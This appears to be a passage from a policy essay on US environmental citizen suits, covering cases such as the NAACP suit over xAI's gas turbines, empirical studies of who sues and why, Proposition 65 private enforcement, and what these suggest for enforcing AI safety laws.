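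In *San Francisco v. EPA*, the court held by five votes to four that the Clean Water Act does not allow such "end-result" conditions. The EPA must work out what a polluter has to do and put that in the permit. The majority pointed out that when several polluters discharge into the same water, its poor condition does not show which of them is to blame. It added that the act protects polluters who comply with their permits, and that this protection would mean little if dirty water alone could put them in breach. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the act's wording covered these conditions and argued that the EPA sometimes needs them because it lacks the information to write precise ones.

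Under the decision, a permit can still set conditions in words rather than numbers, such as requiring a company to clean its storm drains. But environmental groups have lost a broad condition that they could use when a permit had no limit for the pollutant they were worried about. Some states use similar conditions under their own laws, and it is unclear how far citizens can still enforce those in federal court.

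AI safety frameworks contain both kinds of commitment. A promise to keep catastrophic risk low resembles San Francisco's end-result condition, while a promise to test the final version of a model resembles a specific instruction. *San Francisco v. EPA* interprets the Clean Water Act and does not govern SB 53, but a promise about risk would raise a similar practical problem. Anyone enforcing it would first have to persuade a judge how large the risk is, which is harder for courts than comparing two numbers.

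### The suit over xAI's gas turbines

A current case against an AI company shows how the procedure works, although it concerns air pollution rather than the risks of an AI model. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch are suing xAI (now part of SpaceX) and its subsidiary MZX Tech over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state border in Memphis, Tennessee.

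The duty in this case is to get a permit before building a major source of air pollution. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how xAI avoided getting one. On 25 July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans for the turbines. Four days later, the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that they were exempt because they were "mobile", since they would stay on trailers, and "temporary", since each would remain for less than a year. xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August and 27 by December.

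xAI had no permit, and therefore no permit limits to report against, so the NAACP's lawyers had no discharge reports to rely on. They assembled their evidence from public records, xAI's letters to the regulator, aerial photographs and the turbine manufacturers' specifications. They calculated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can damage the lungs.

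The NAACP sent its notice of intent on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. To establish standing, it named members who live near the turbines, two of them less than a mile away. One member, Stephanie Norvell, a cancer survivor with a heart condition, said she feared that gardening or walking outside would harm her health. The brief also cited MZX Tech's study of a different set of turbines, for which the company did get a permit. Those turbines would emit less than a quarter as much nitrogen oxides as the ones in the suit, yet the study projected that their pollution would exceed official significance levels up to 20 kilometres away.

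Neither the state nor the EPA brought its own case, so the diligent prosecution bar did not apply. Instead, the federal government tried to end the NAACP's case. The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the right to join includes a right to have the suit dismissed. The department reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, and that the penalties would go to the Treasury. It also argued that the suit threatened national security because the US military uses xAI's model Grok. Mississippi also opposed the suit.

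*DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, called the argument novel and noted that it could extend to other environmental statutes. Congress has expressly authorized the government to dismiss some private suits over fraud against the government, but the Clean Air Act contains no such provision.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's argument on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would allow it to end the suit by itself, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of two legal organisations representing the NAACP.

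On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brown did not consider the turbines exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI it needed no permit, but held that this did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs seek to remedy harm to themselves and so "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) added that Brown confirmed the NAACP's standing under the statute.

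These rulings let the case continue but do not impose a penalty. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting the 199 days from the NAACP's filing to the October ruling could bring a penalty of up to $24.8 million. The government could appeal, and Beveridge & Diamond expected the question of the government's power over citizen suits to reach the higher courts quickly. Several Fifth Circuit judges dissenting in the ExxonMobil case had raised related doubts about private enforcement.

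Meanwhile xAI kept adding turbines, reaching 33 by the time the NAACP sued and 46 in May, according to News From The States. In October Earthjustice put the plant's potential nitrogen oxide emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year, about three times the figure for the original 27 turbines. The NAACP had asked in May for an order to stop the turbines while the case continued, and Brown scheduled a hearing for August, but no such order appears in the accounts of her October rulings. Six months is fast for a federal lawsuit, but xAI expanded the plant during that time.

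Because it had an independent right to sue, the NAACP could put the question to a judge even though the state had approved xAI's conduct and the federal government actively supported the company. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, predicted in August that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that private parties can still enforce the law when an agency fails to act, even if a state agency has signed off. If its argument succeeds on appeal, the federal government could presumably use the same reasoning against a future federal citizen suit over an AI model that it considered important to national security.

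### How many suits groups bring

To find out how often people use these rights, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun analysed Justice Department records of environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016, along with suits against private parties from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The total stayed within about 15% of 350 cases a year, including suits by companies, trade associations and local governments. Environmental groups were plaintiffs in 2,378 cases, or about 149 a year nationwide.

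Almost 85% of citizen suits were against the federal government, and only 18% were enforcement actions against private parties, so the kind of suit the NAACP brought is unusual. (The two shares add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some suits named both the government and a private party.)

Citizens filed more suits against private parties under the Clean Water Act than under any other act, but the number was still small. About 19,000 facilities had permits to discharge pollutants, and state and federal authorities brought about 10,500 enforcement actions over the 16 years. In a typical year, the government acted against about one facility in 29, while citizens sued about one private polluter for every 1,800 facilities.

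The suits were also concentrated in a few places. Under the pollution statutes, California averaged about 22 cases a year and Washington state about nine. No other state averaged more than four, although the District of Columbia, where many people sue federal agencies, had about 13. Only 18 states averaged more than one. Louisiana, which has a large chemical industry, had about two a year, and Texas was not in the top 15. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun estimated that only about six suits a year nationwide were environmental justice suits, which typically concern pollution in poor or minority communities.

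Money is part of the explanation. The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation, estimated in 1984 that an environmental case cost $40,000 on average, roughly $125,000 in today's money, and that some cost five times as much. Fee shifting recovered less of this cost than its supporters might expect. Judges awarded fees in 18.4% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, 15.5% in the Tenth, 12.3% in the Seventh, 11.5% in the D.C. Circuit, and between 4% and 9% elsewhere. The average and median awards fell substantially over the period.

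These rates are low partly because many plaintiffs lose. Environmental groups succeeded in 44% of their cases in the D.C. Circuit, 40% in the Ninth Circuit and 32% elsewhere. But they won much more often than judges awarded fees, so many successful groups apparently received no court-ordered fees. Some may have negotiated payment in settlements.

### Where groups sue

If citizen suits make up for weak enforcement, states where the authorities do little should have more of them. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun tested this with a regression, which estimates how closely each factor is related to the number of suits when the others stay the same. The table gives their results for the pollution statutes.

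| Factor in a state | Strength of the link with the number of suits | Probability of a link this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of environmental groups | 0.77 | Below 0.1% |
| Being in the Ninth Circuit | 0.34 | 0.1% |
| Number of air and water permits | 0.18 | 5% |
| Political leaning | −0.16 | 12% |
| Expected fee awards | 0.09 | 28% |
| Government enforcement rate | 0.02 | 87% |

The middle column puts the factors on a common scale, where 0 means no link to the number of suits. The number of environmental groups has by far the strongest link. A state with 100 more groups than another had about 31 more suits over the period, or two more a year. Being in the Ninth Circuit, which environmental lawyers consider favourable, was associated with about 53 more suits, or three more a year. The enforcement rate had almost no link.

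Groups did not sue more where enforcement was weak, which counts against the idea that citizen suits are a safety net. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also argue that the suits reinforce inequality between states, because groups sue where public support and state programmes are already strong. This may push polluting projects towards states with fewer suits and laxer rules. The regression supports only part of this argument. It links suits to the presence of environmental groups, but the relationship between suits and strict enforcement is close to zero. The study also did not track whether any projects moved.

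Adelman and Reilly-Diakun treat the number of groups as a sign of public support for environmental protection, but groups might also open offices where they expect to sue. The regression therefore can't show that paying for a new group in Louisiana would produce more suits there. It does suggest that a legal right is of little use where no organisation has the staff to exercise it.

### Why both critics and supporters expect too much

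Adelman and Reilly-Diakun conclude that both critics and supporters overestimate citizen suits. Private groups bring too few cases to override the government's priorities or impose their values on local communities, as critics fear, and they mostly sue where the public shares their concerns. The suits are also too rare and too concentrated for citizens to step in reliably when the authorities fail, as supporters hope.

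They suggest making legal fees easier to recover where local enforcement is weak, or where a violation harms people's health or an underserved community. Another option is to give the plaintiff part of the fine. They also propose a public database of citizen suits, so that groups can see which places they are neglecting.

Counting lawsuits measures influence imperfectly. The study does not count notices of intent to sue that persuaded a company to comply, and a legal database can miss suits that settle before a judge writes an opinion. A case against a federal agency may also have much wider effects than a case against one factory, because thousands of plants may have to comply if a group forces the EPA to tighten a national standard. The numbers are therefore stronger evidence that citizens can't police many individual polluters than that citizen suits achieve little.

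The data are also ten years old and end before Donald Trump's first presidency, when environmental groups repeatedly sued over the weakening of federal rules. No later count appears to cover all the major statutes in the same detail. The xAI case does not fit the older pattern, because Mississippi was not among the 15 busiest states for any type of environmental case. But the NAACP did not have to pay for the suit alone, because Earthjustice, which represents its clients free of charge, and the Southern Environmental Law Center supplied the lawyers.

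## Do outside challengers pick the right targets?

Outside challengers often find serious problems that an agency has missed or avoided. But they choose cases according to where they have staff, which courts they trust and who will pay their lawyers. US evidence suggests that people who petition an agency to protect endangered species choose species about as well as the agency does, while people who can make money from lawsuits bring cases of much more mixed quality.

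Critics argue that private enforcers pull attention away from the worst risks. A group that can afford only one lawsuit has good reason to choose a case it can win about a river its donors know, even if a remote chemical plant does more harm. If it sues an agency, officials may have to put the group's priority ahead of their own. *How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change* (Mance, 2023) argues that private enforcers worsen climate change and inequality by using environmental law to put private interests first. *A Cottage Industry* (Jansma, 2026), a law firm's blog post about defending stormwater cases, describes California's industrial stormwater suits as a business model that a few groups and even fewer law firms run for the legal fees.

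An AI watchdog would face similar temptations. It is much easier to prove that a company published a document three days late than that it underestimated how much its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Filing the easy complaint may use up time that the attorney general needed for the hard one.

Defenders of citizen suits reply that an agency's priorities do not always reflect the worst risks. Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Legal Planet's *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* that knowledge about the environment is spread among many people in many places. A biologist who has studied one valley for ten years may know that a snail there is dying out when no official does. Outsiders can also raise a problem that an agency has avoided because acting would anger a powerful industry. The argument about scattered knowledge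 applies better to a model's failures in schools and hospitals, which teachers and doctors may notice, than to a dispute over a company's own safety tests.

### Who threatens to sue, and who goes through with it

Supporters of the Clean Water Act's citizen suits saw them as a way to enforce the law when the government did too little. In 1971 Senator Philip Hart complained that federal authorities had the legal power to stop a company from polluting Lake Superior but had not used it, while the public had no such power.

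Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, tested whether the suits work this way, using records that earlier researchers had not analysed. Plaintiffs must send a notice of intent before suing. Gardner obtained the EPA's database of these notices through a freedom of information request and matched them to federal court records by the parties' names, which made it possible to study threats that never became lawsuits. Of the 2,907 notices in the main analysis of outcomes, 1,108 led to a suit.

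Organised groups sent most of the notices. Between 2003 and 2012, more than a third came from groups that each sent at least 50. Gardner used a regression to find out what made a notice likely in a given county and year. The full model covered 27,728 combinations of county and year and allowed for differences between states. Moving from a state with 81 environmental nonprofits to one with 1,094 raised the chance of a notice from about 3.8% to 5.5%, an increase of roughly 45%. (Gardner describes it as 70%, which does not match those two figures.)

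More groups meant more notices in areas with liberal federal appeals courts, where the judges were likely to be sympathetic, but additional groups had no detectable effect in areas with the most conservative courts. How well a river is protected may therefore depend partly on which presidents appointed the local judges.

The notices do provide some support for Hart's view. In states with many groups, a notice was about 0.8 percentage points more likely where the EPA had recorded few violations than where it had recorded many, an increase of 18% over the usual rate. Gardner reads this as limited gap-filling, since a notice is an easy way to put pressure on a company even without conclusive evidence. But few recorded violations could also mean that local companies were obeying the law.

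The pattern changes when plaintiffs sue, which costs much more than sending a notice. Gardner's second model estimates both whether a plaintiff went on to sue and whether the case ended in the plaintiff's favour. It counts every settlement as favourable, whatever its terms. In the table, a positive number means the factor made the result more likely, and "experience" is the number of notices the plaintiff sent.

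| Factor | Going on to sue | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's experience | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| Conservative appeals court | −0.58 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| EPA penalties in the area | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Experience combined with a conservative court | 0.33 (not significant) | −1.20 |
| Experience combined with high EPA penalties | 0.67 | 0.20 (not significant) |

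The most experienced groups turned about 56% of their notices into lawsuits, compared with 32% for people who sent only one. Gardner estimates that one-time plaintiffs got a favourable result in about 70% of their cases and the most experienced groups in about 50%, although Gardner writes in the introduction that groups are more likely to win. In the most conservative courts, the gap widened to 70% against 12%. Gardner suggests that one-time plaintiffs sue only when existing law clearly supports them, while groups try new arguments in the hope of setting a precedent. A group's lower success rate is therefore not good evidence that it chose unimportant targets.

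The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that outside groups act as a backstop. Experienced groups that sent a notice were almost certain to sue in areas where the EPA had imposed heavy penalties, but much less likely to sue where it had imposed few. One-time plaintiffs were equally likely to sue in both. Suppose the EPA has fined several factories on one river and ignored equally dirty factories on another. Groups acting as a backstop would focus on the second river, but Gardner's results suggest that an experienced group that sent notices on both would be more likely to sue on the first.

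An EPA penalty saves groups that sue the polluter much of the cost of an investigation. The groups can also negotiate settlements in which the polluter pays for environmental projects, some of which the groups oversee. Gardner points out that this rewards groups for suing polluters the EPA has already caught. Outsiders who challenge AI developers might depend on official findings even more, since they have no equivalent of discharge reports.

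Distance also affects which targets challengers pick. Gardner quotes old Sierra Club files in which the club turned down promising cases because they were "simply too far away" from its San Francisco headquarters. When plaintiffs in Louisiana asked it to join their case, its director replied that the club got far more requests than it could handle. In Gardner's more recent data, Louisiana, Indiana and the Carolinas still had relatively few citizen actions despite having some of the country's largest discharges of water pollution.

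A more favourable explanation is that the EPA may impose the most penalties where pollution is worst, in which case groups that follow its penalties are also following the harm. Gardner doubts this, arguing that notices tend to come from places with many groups rather than many polluters, but the full regression does not support that contrast. A typical increase in the number of facilities with discharge permits raised the odds of a notice by about 28%, while a similar increase in the number of groups raised them by about 14%.

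Groups may also behave differently when the EPA withdraws from enforcement nationwide. Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds* described groups gathering evidence for new suits a year into President Trump's second term. One law firm's clients had received four notices in three weeks. The article added that the increase was hard to quantify, and Gardner's data end long before the increase began.

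### Which species outsiders try to protect

To judge whether outsiders choose well, researchers need to know how serious each target is. Records kept under the Endangered Species Act include this information, though Gardner's data do not. The US Fish and Wildlife Service can add a threatened species to the protected list on its own initiative. Anyone can also petition the service to add one, and can sue if it misses a deadline or rejects the petition. The act requires the service to consider only how threatened the species is, and the service gives each listed species a threat score.

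Biber and Brosi published the first comparison in 2010. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts* found that species protected through petitions and lawsuits were at least as deserving as those the service chose itself. In 2012 they published a fuller test in *Science*, covering 913 land and freshwater species that the service had listed since 1986. For each species they recorded its threat score, whether protecting it conflicted with economic development, and whether it was a full species or only a subspecies or local population.

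| Outsiders' species, compared with the rest | All that outsiders petitioned for or sued over | Petitioned for | Sued over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a greater threat | Yes (p = 0.0005) | No clear difference (p = 0.09) | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| More often in conflict with development | Yes (p = 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.0001) | No clear difference (p = 0.19) |
| More often a subspecies or local population | Yes (p = 0.005) | Yes (p = 0.0006) | Borderline (p = 0.06) |

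The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were really none. The top row contradicts the main charge, since the species that outsiders persuaded the service to protect were in no less danger than the ones it chose itself, and if anything were in more. Critics would predict the other two rows, because they suspect that some groups look for a rare animal on land they want to keep free of houses or mines, and that a group that cannot find a threatened species will settle for a threatened subspecies.

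Biber and Brosi therefore checked whether these politically convenient choices were less in need of protection. Across the whole list, species in conflict with development were more threatened than the others, which makes sense because development destroys habitat. Among these species, those that outsiders chose were more threatened than those the service chose (p = 0.046). Subspecies were about as threatened as full species, and the subspecies that outsiders chose were probably at least as threatened as the service's (p = 0.08).

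The service itself assigned the threat scores used in the comparison, so petitioners could not inflate them, and Biber and Brosi found no systematic difference when they checked the scores against a conservation nonprofit's data. The comparison could include only species that had been listed, which might have hidden many bad petitions. But the service eventually listed a higher share of the species outsiders petitioned for than of the species on its own candidate list, though the data did not allow a formal statistical test of that difference.

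The result on conflict with development is less consistent across the two studies. In the 2010 study, the conflict appeared among species that outsiders had sued over. In the larger study, it appeared among species they had petitioned for, with no clear difference for lawsuits. This makes it hard to say whether litigation in particular helps an agency resist political pressure.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property rights, largely accepted the finding that the service avoids some species for political reasons, but thought the petition system was harmful anyway. It argued that the system often leads to "pretextual listings", in which a group gets a species protected to stop a building project. It also complained about "mega petitions" covering hundreds of species at once. The service cannot answer these in time, so the petitioners sue, obtain a friendly settlement and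 collect their legal fees.

Biber replied in Legal Planet's *On “pretextual” listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* that the act does not consider anyone's motives. If a homeowner who dislikes a planned housing estate finds a frog there that is really dying out, the law has worked as Congress intended. He compared this to a market, where selfish people can still produce useful things. E&E News' *How the courthouse came to be a major habitat for the ESA* reported that he still thinks petitions and lawsuits help protect the species most at risk.

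This answers the complaint about motives well, but not the one about mega petitions. A hundred petitions may each concern a species in real danger and still take up staff time that the service needed for a species in greater danger. Biber and Brosi compared species that reached the list, not those that waited longer because of someone else's petition.

### Deadline suits and "sue and settle"

Deadline suits against agencies are mainly about delay. In 2011 the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect the emperor penguin, and in 2014 the service acknowledged that the bird might need protection. Little else happened until the centre sued in 2020 and obtained a deadline. The service listed the penguin as threatened in 2022.

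Agencies usually settle these cases because they have clearly missed the deadline. Critics call the practice "sue and settle" and suspect collusion, in which a friendly group sues and the agency agrees to issue a rule it already wanted, without involving the companies that must obey it. At a 2015 hearing (*Senate Hearing 114-80*), Senator Mike Rounds said the practice "overwhelms regulatory agencies". In 2013, Scott Pruitt, who later ran the EPA, and 11 other state attorneys general sued the agency, accusing it of encouraging such cases. A federal judge quickly dismissed the suit, according to High Country News.

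*Environmental Litigation* (2014), a report that House Republicans requested from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 32 most economically significant rules that the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013. Nine of them followed settlements of suits over missed deadlines, all under the Clean Air Act. The EPA was between ten months and more than 23 years late when it settled.

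The auditors found little evidence of collusion over content. Each of the seven settlements behind the nine rules set a timetable without dictating what the final rule would require. Since 1986, the Justice Department has restricted settlements that turn an agency's choice into a duty, and officials could recall only one exception for the EPA. The public could comment on the draft settlements, but none drew more than 19 comments, and the EPA did not withdraw from any settlement because of them.

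The auditors concluded that deadline suits had a limited effect on the EPA's priorities. Officials told them that the suits affected when and in what order the agency issued rules, but not which rules it issued. However, in one part of the agency, setting priorities was mostly a matter of choosing the order. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its standards for toxic air pollution from each type of industry, generally every eight years. By October 2014 the agency had completed 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after deadline suits, and another 57 were overdue.

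Outsiders had effectively decided which industries the air-toxics office would examine first. The office was devoting most of its resources for these reviews to 27 standards covered by a single 2011 settlement, and it had still missed some of the deadlines. The audit did not examine whether those 27 were the most dangerous of the overdue standards, so it does not show whether the plaintiffs chose well. But the office had completed only one review that did not follow a lawsuit, which suggests it would have completed few without the plaintiffs.

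A second audit found clearer signs that lawsuits displace other agency work. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2017) counted 141 deadline suits under the listing section of the Endangered Species Act from fiscal year 2005 to 2015, involving 1,441 species. The Fish and Wildlife Service told auditors that it had postponed other listing work to comply with the settlements. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most marine species, reported no significant effect, partly because it receives fewer petitions.

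These agencies had a backlog because Congress had given them more duties than they could perform on time. *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (2017), a study of listings from 1983 to 2014, found that the number of species listed each year rose with the listing budget. When the budget is fixed, a lawsuit can speed up one species' listing mainly by delaying another's. The Fish and Wildlife Service responded to its backlog with a seven-year plan that ranks overdue decisions by priority. A court can use such a ranking to see which decisions a new deadline would delay.

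A future AI regulator with a statutory duty to answer complaints could have the same problem. If it had to answer each complaint about a model by a strict deadline, one group could fill its schedule with a hundred well-founded complaints about minor matters.

### When private enforcers can profit

Some supporters of the Clean Water Act had wanted to give citizens a share of the penalties they won, but Congress did not agree. California's voters did give citizens a share when they passed Proposition 65 in 1986. The law requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn people can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A private person who enforces the law keeps 25% of the penalty and can recover legal fees.

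Legal fees are much more important than the private enforcer's share of the penalty. According to the California Attorney General, 829 settlements in 2018 were worth a total of $35.2 million. Legal fees and costs made up 77.5% ($27.3 million), civil penalties 17.1% ($6.0 million) and other payments 5.4%. If private enforcers received their usual quarter of all the penalties, they earned about $1.5 million, and legal fees and costs were 18 times as much. The average settlement was about $42,000, which is less than many businesses would pay for a trial.

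The annual summaries in the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* stop at 2019, but private counts suggest that the number of settlements has grown. *CA Proposition 65* (2025), by the product-testing company Bureau Veritas, lists 334 settlements and judgments over metals in the third quarter of 2025, 68% of the total. That implies about 490 settlements and judgments in three months, more than half the figure for all of 2018, although the two sources may count cases differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reported in July that private enforcers had already sent more than 2,600 notices of violation this year.

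Some of this activity concerns serious hazards. Lead accounted for 297 of the cases in the Bureau Veritas summary, and food and dietary supplements for 56% of them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who credited enforcement of Proposition 65 with significantly reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewellery and other products. He did not separate the results of private suits from those of the state's own. Testing a spice or a protein powder for lead is also quite cheap, so the same cases may attract both people who care about children's health and people who want a quick settlement.

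Other targets are harder to justify. In an article on alcohol-related notices, the National Law Review reported that one enforcer sent 143 notices to Santa Monica restaurants in 2024 for failing to display warnings. California had already made such cases less profitable. A restaurant that puts up the sign within 14 days can pay a fixed penalty, originally $500, and does not owe the enforcer's legal fees. When the article appeared, only five of the 143 notices had ended in a $500 payment. The enforcer's one-quarter share of those payments would have been $625.

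Private enforcers have also demanded warnings that turned out to be unlawful. They filed more than 100 suits over diethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics, before the attorney general conceded in June 2026 that forcing companies to print cancer warnings about it violates the First Amendment. In a separate case, a federal court permanently barred both the state and private enforcers from requiring warnings about acrylamide in food, because scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer in people. The state appealed that ruling in June 2025. Private enforcers who expect most defendants to settle have little reason to stop suing, even when a public prosecutor who doubted the science could decline to bring the cases.

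The strongest evidence against the profit motive comes from settlements that did little or nothing for the public. The California Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials' *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes four that the attorney general opposed. One, with the food company Bumble Bee, let people's exposure to mercury increase without any warning. Another, over benzene from propane tanks, provided for warnings that the attorney general believed would never reach consumers. Judges approved both. In a third case, a judge wrote that the legal fees "appear to be excessive" and then approved them. The attorney general succeeded only in the fourth, against Amazon, and the dispute over fees delayed the rest of that settlement.

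The attorney general chose these examples, so they do not show how common bad settlements are. But the legislature considered the problem widespread. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) concluded that unscrupulous people had abused the law for 40 years by seeking quick settlements with generous fees, even though many of their suits concerned actual violations. A suit over an actual violation can therefore still be a poor use of everyone's time.

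California has repeatedly tightened the rules but kept the right to sue. Since 2001, an enforcer who alleges a missing warning has had to certify that a qualified person reviewed the evidence and that the case has merit. Since 2017, if the attorney general reviews a notice and finds no merit in it, he has had to say so in writing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further reform, AB 2577, on 27 September 2026, after the Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0.

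Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2577* (2026), a judge may approve a private settlement only if it is in the public interest and provides a public benefit. If the attorney general objects to the legal fees and the judge finds them unjustified, the judge can approve the rest of the settlement at once and decide the fees later. This would have prevented the delay in the Amazon case. An early version of the bill required every settlement over a missing warning either to reduce exposure to the chemical or to add the warning. The final version only presumes that a settlement that does either benefits the public. This should make it harder for a judge to approve another settlement like Bumble Bee's, but an enforcer can still qualify for the presumption by getting one more restaurant to post a warning sign.

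## Do citizen suits strengthen public enforcement or replace it?

Citizen suits appear to partly strengthen public enforcement and partly replace it. The most direct study of US environmental suits found that they led public agencies to inspect more but punish less. It is still unclear whether polluters face more pressure overall.

Politicians who supported the citizen suit provision of the 1970 Clean Air Act gave two different reasons for it. According to *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* (Coplan, 2014), they first complained that agencies enforced the law laxly, and later argued that private suits would efficiently supplement limited public resources. A suit might shame a lax agency into acting or reveal a violation it had missed, which economists call crowding in. An agency that is short of money may leave one polluter to a private group and pursue another, which is called crowding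 out. This can be sensible, but an agency can also do it to avoid confronting a powerful company.

### Why an agency might leave punishment to others

*Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007) presents a mathematical model of the agency's choice. *Citizen suits and reputation costs in a model of limited enforcement* (Pemberton, 2009) describes the order of moves. The agency first announces how often it will punish violators. The company then decides how much to spend on reducing pollution, although chance also affects how much it emits. If the company breaks the law and the agency does nothing, a citizen group can sue, but it does so only if it expects to gain more than the case will cost. The agency anticipates the group's likely response when it chooses its policy.

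As a simplified example, suppose a factory must spend $60,000 to comply with its permit. The agency can fine it $100,000 for a violation, but has enough staff to punish at most half of all violations. When the agency doesn't act, the factory has a 40% chance of losing a citizen suit that would cost it $100,000, so the expected penalty from a suit is $40,000.

| Expected penalty from a citizen suit if the agency does not act | Share of violations the agency punishes | Factory's total expected penalty |
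|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $60,000 |
| $40,000 | 33% | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | 20% | $60,000 |

In the top two rows, the agency does all it can. Once the threat of a suit exceeds $20,000, the agency can do less and complying will still be worthwhile for the factory. In the third row, for instance, the factory faces a one-third chance of a $100,000 fine and a two-thirds chance of being left to the group, for a total expected penalty of $60,000. This matches Langpap's main result that the agency uses its full power when the expected penalty from a citizen suit is low, and relies more on the suits as that penalty rises.

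The agency's retreat does no harm in this example as long as the group keeps suing. But if the group loses its funding after the agency has cut back to 20%, the factory's expected penalty falls to $20,000, a third of the cost of complying. Private groups bring few suits against polluters, so an agency that relied on them would be taking a considerable risk.

Langpap concludes that private enforcement may lower the total cost to society as long as the agency's cheaper options, such as administrative proceedings, do not block citizen suits. If those options do block suits, a company that expects to lose a large lawsuit has good reason to welcome a small official fine. The details of the diligent prosecution bar therefore affect whether public and private enforcement work well together.

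Other economists disagree about whether the combination helps. Pemberton contrasts two views. Naysnerski and Tietenberg argued in 1992 that citizen suits work like an increase in the agency's budget if they cost less than the agency's own cases. Heyes and Rickman argued in 1999 that the suits can make pollution worse because they interfere with bargaining between agencies and companies. An inspector might overlook a minor breach at one plant if the company fixes a serious leak at another. If a group can sue over the minor breach anyway, the inspector has nothing to offer and the company may not fix the leak. This is a good argument against suing over every breach, but it assumes that the agency uses its discretion to get a better result for the public.

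Suits against the agency itself can also weaken enforcement, because the agency has to pay to defend them. If inspecting a plant and following up costs $40,000, a budget of $1 million covers 25 plants. If litigation adds $10,000 per plant, the same budget covers only 20. In Pemberton's model, companies break the law more when enforcement weakens, unless publicity from the lawsuit threatens their reputation enough to offset the weaker enforcement.

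An agency might also deliberately inspect less, hoping that victims will start checking for themselves. *On the interplay of public and private law enforcement with multiple victims* (Feess 2024) suggests that this would achieve little. When a violation threatens many people and any one of them could stop it by detecting it, each is tempted to leave the checking to someone else. In the model, an agency that reduces its inspections below full frequency can induce only one more private party to inspect.

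### What agencies did when citizens sued

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tested these predictions with data on individual cases instead of national totals. They found that citizen suits increased public monitoring but significantly reduced public sanctions.

Comparing places with many suits to places with few would not have shown this. A badly polluted river attracts both lawyers and inspectors, so suits could appear to cause inspections when pollution caused both. Groups may also follow the EPA's penalties when they choose whom to sue, as Gardner found, which could make suits appear to increase penalties.

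Langpap and Shimshack therefore used features of the courts as instruments, which are things that change how many suits people bring but have no other connection with how the agency behaves. Suppose two districts have equally dirty factories, but the judges in one are friendlier to environmental plaintiffs. Groups file ten suits there and two in the other district. If the agency carries out 60 inspections in the friendlier district and 44 in the other, the eight additional suits come with 16 additional inspections, or two per suit. Pollution can't explain the difference because it is the same in both districts.

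The method assumes that courts affect the agency only through citizen suits, which is debatable because the agency brings its own cases before the same judges. Friendly judges might encourage it to inspect more, since it would be more likely to win any resulting case, and this could explain some of the increase in monitoring. The fall in sanctions is harder to explain this way, because friendly judges should make public penalties easier to obtain. However, companies in those districts might settle informally with the agency before it imposes a formal sanction.

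A fall in public sanctions does not necessarily mean that polluters were punished less. If a group wins a $60,000 penalty against a company that the agency would have fined $20,000, the company pays more even though the agency did less. If the group settles for $5,000, the company pays less. The extra inspections may also deter violations. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), a review of earlier research, concluded that monitoring and enforcement significantly reduce both violations and emissions. Citizen suits increase inspections but reduce public sanctions, so they could raise or lower pollution overall.

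Gardner points out that Langpap and Shimshack examined only suits that plaintiffs filed. Many notices of intent to sue never lead to a suit, but some may still prompt the agency or the company to act.

In a single case, coincidence can easily be mistaken for a private suit prompting public enforcement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI just after the nonprofits did, but he was already investigating the company, so their lawsuit can't have prompted his investigation.

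### Does private pressure reduce pollution?

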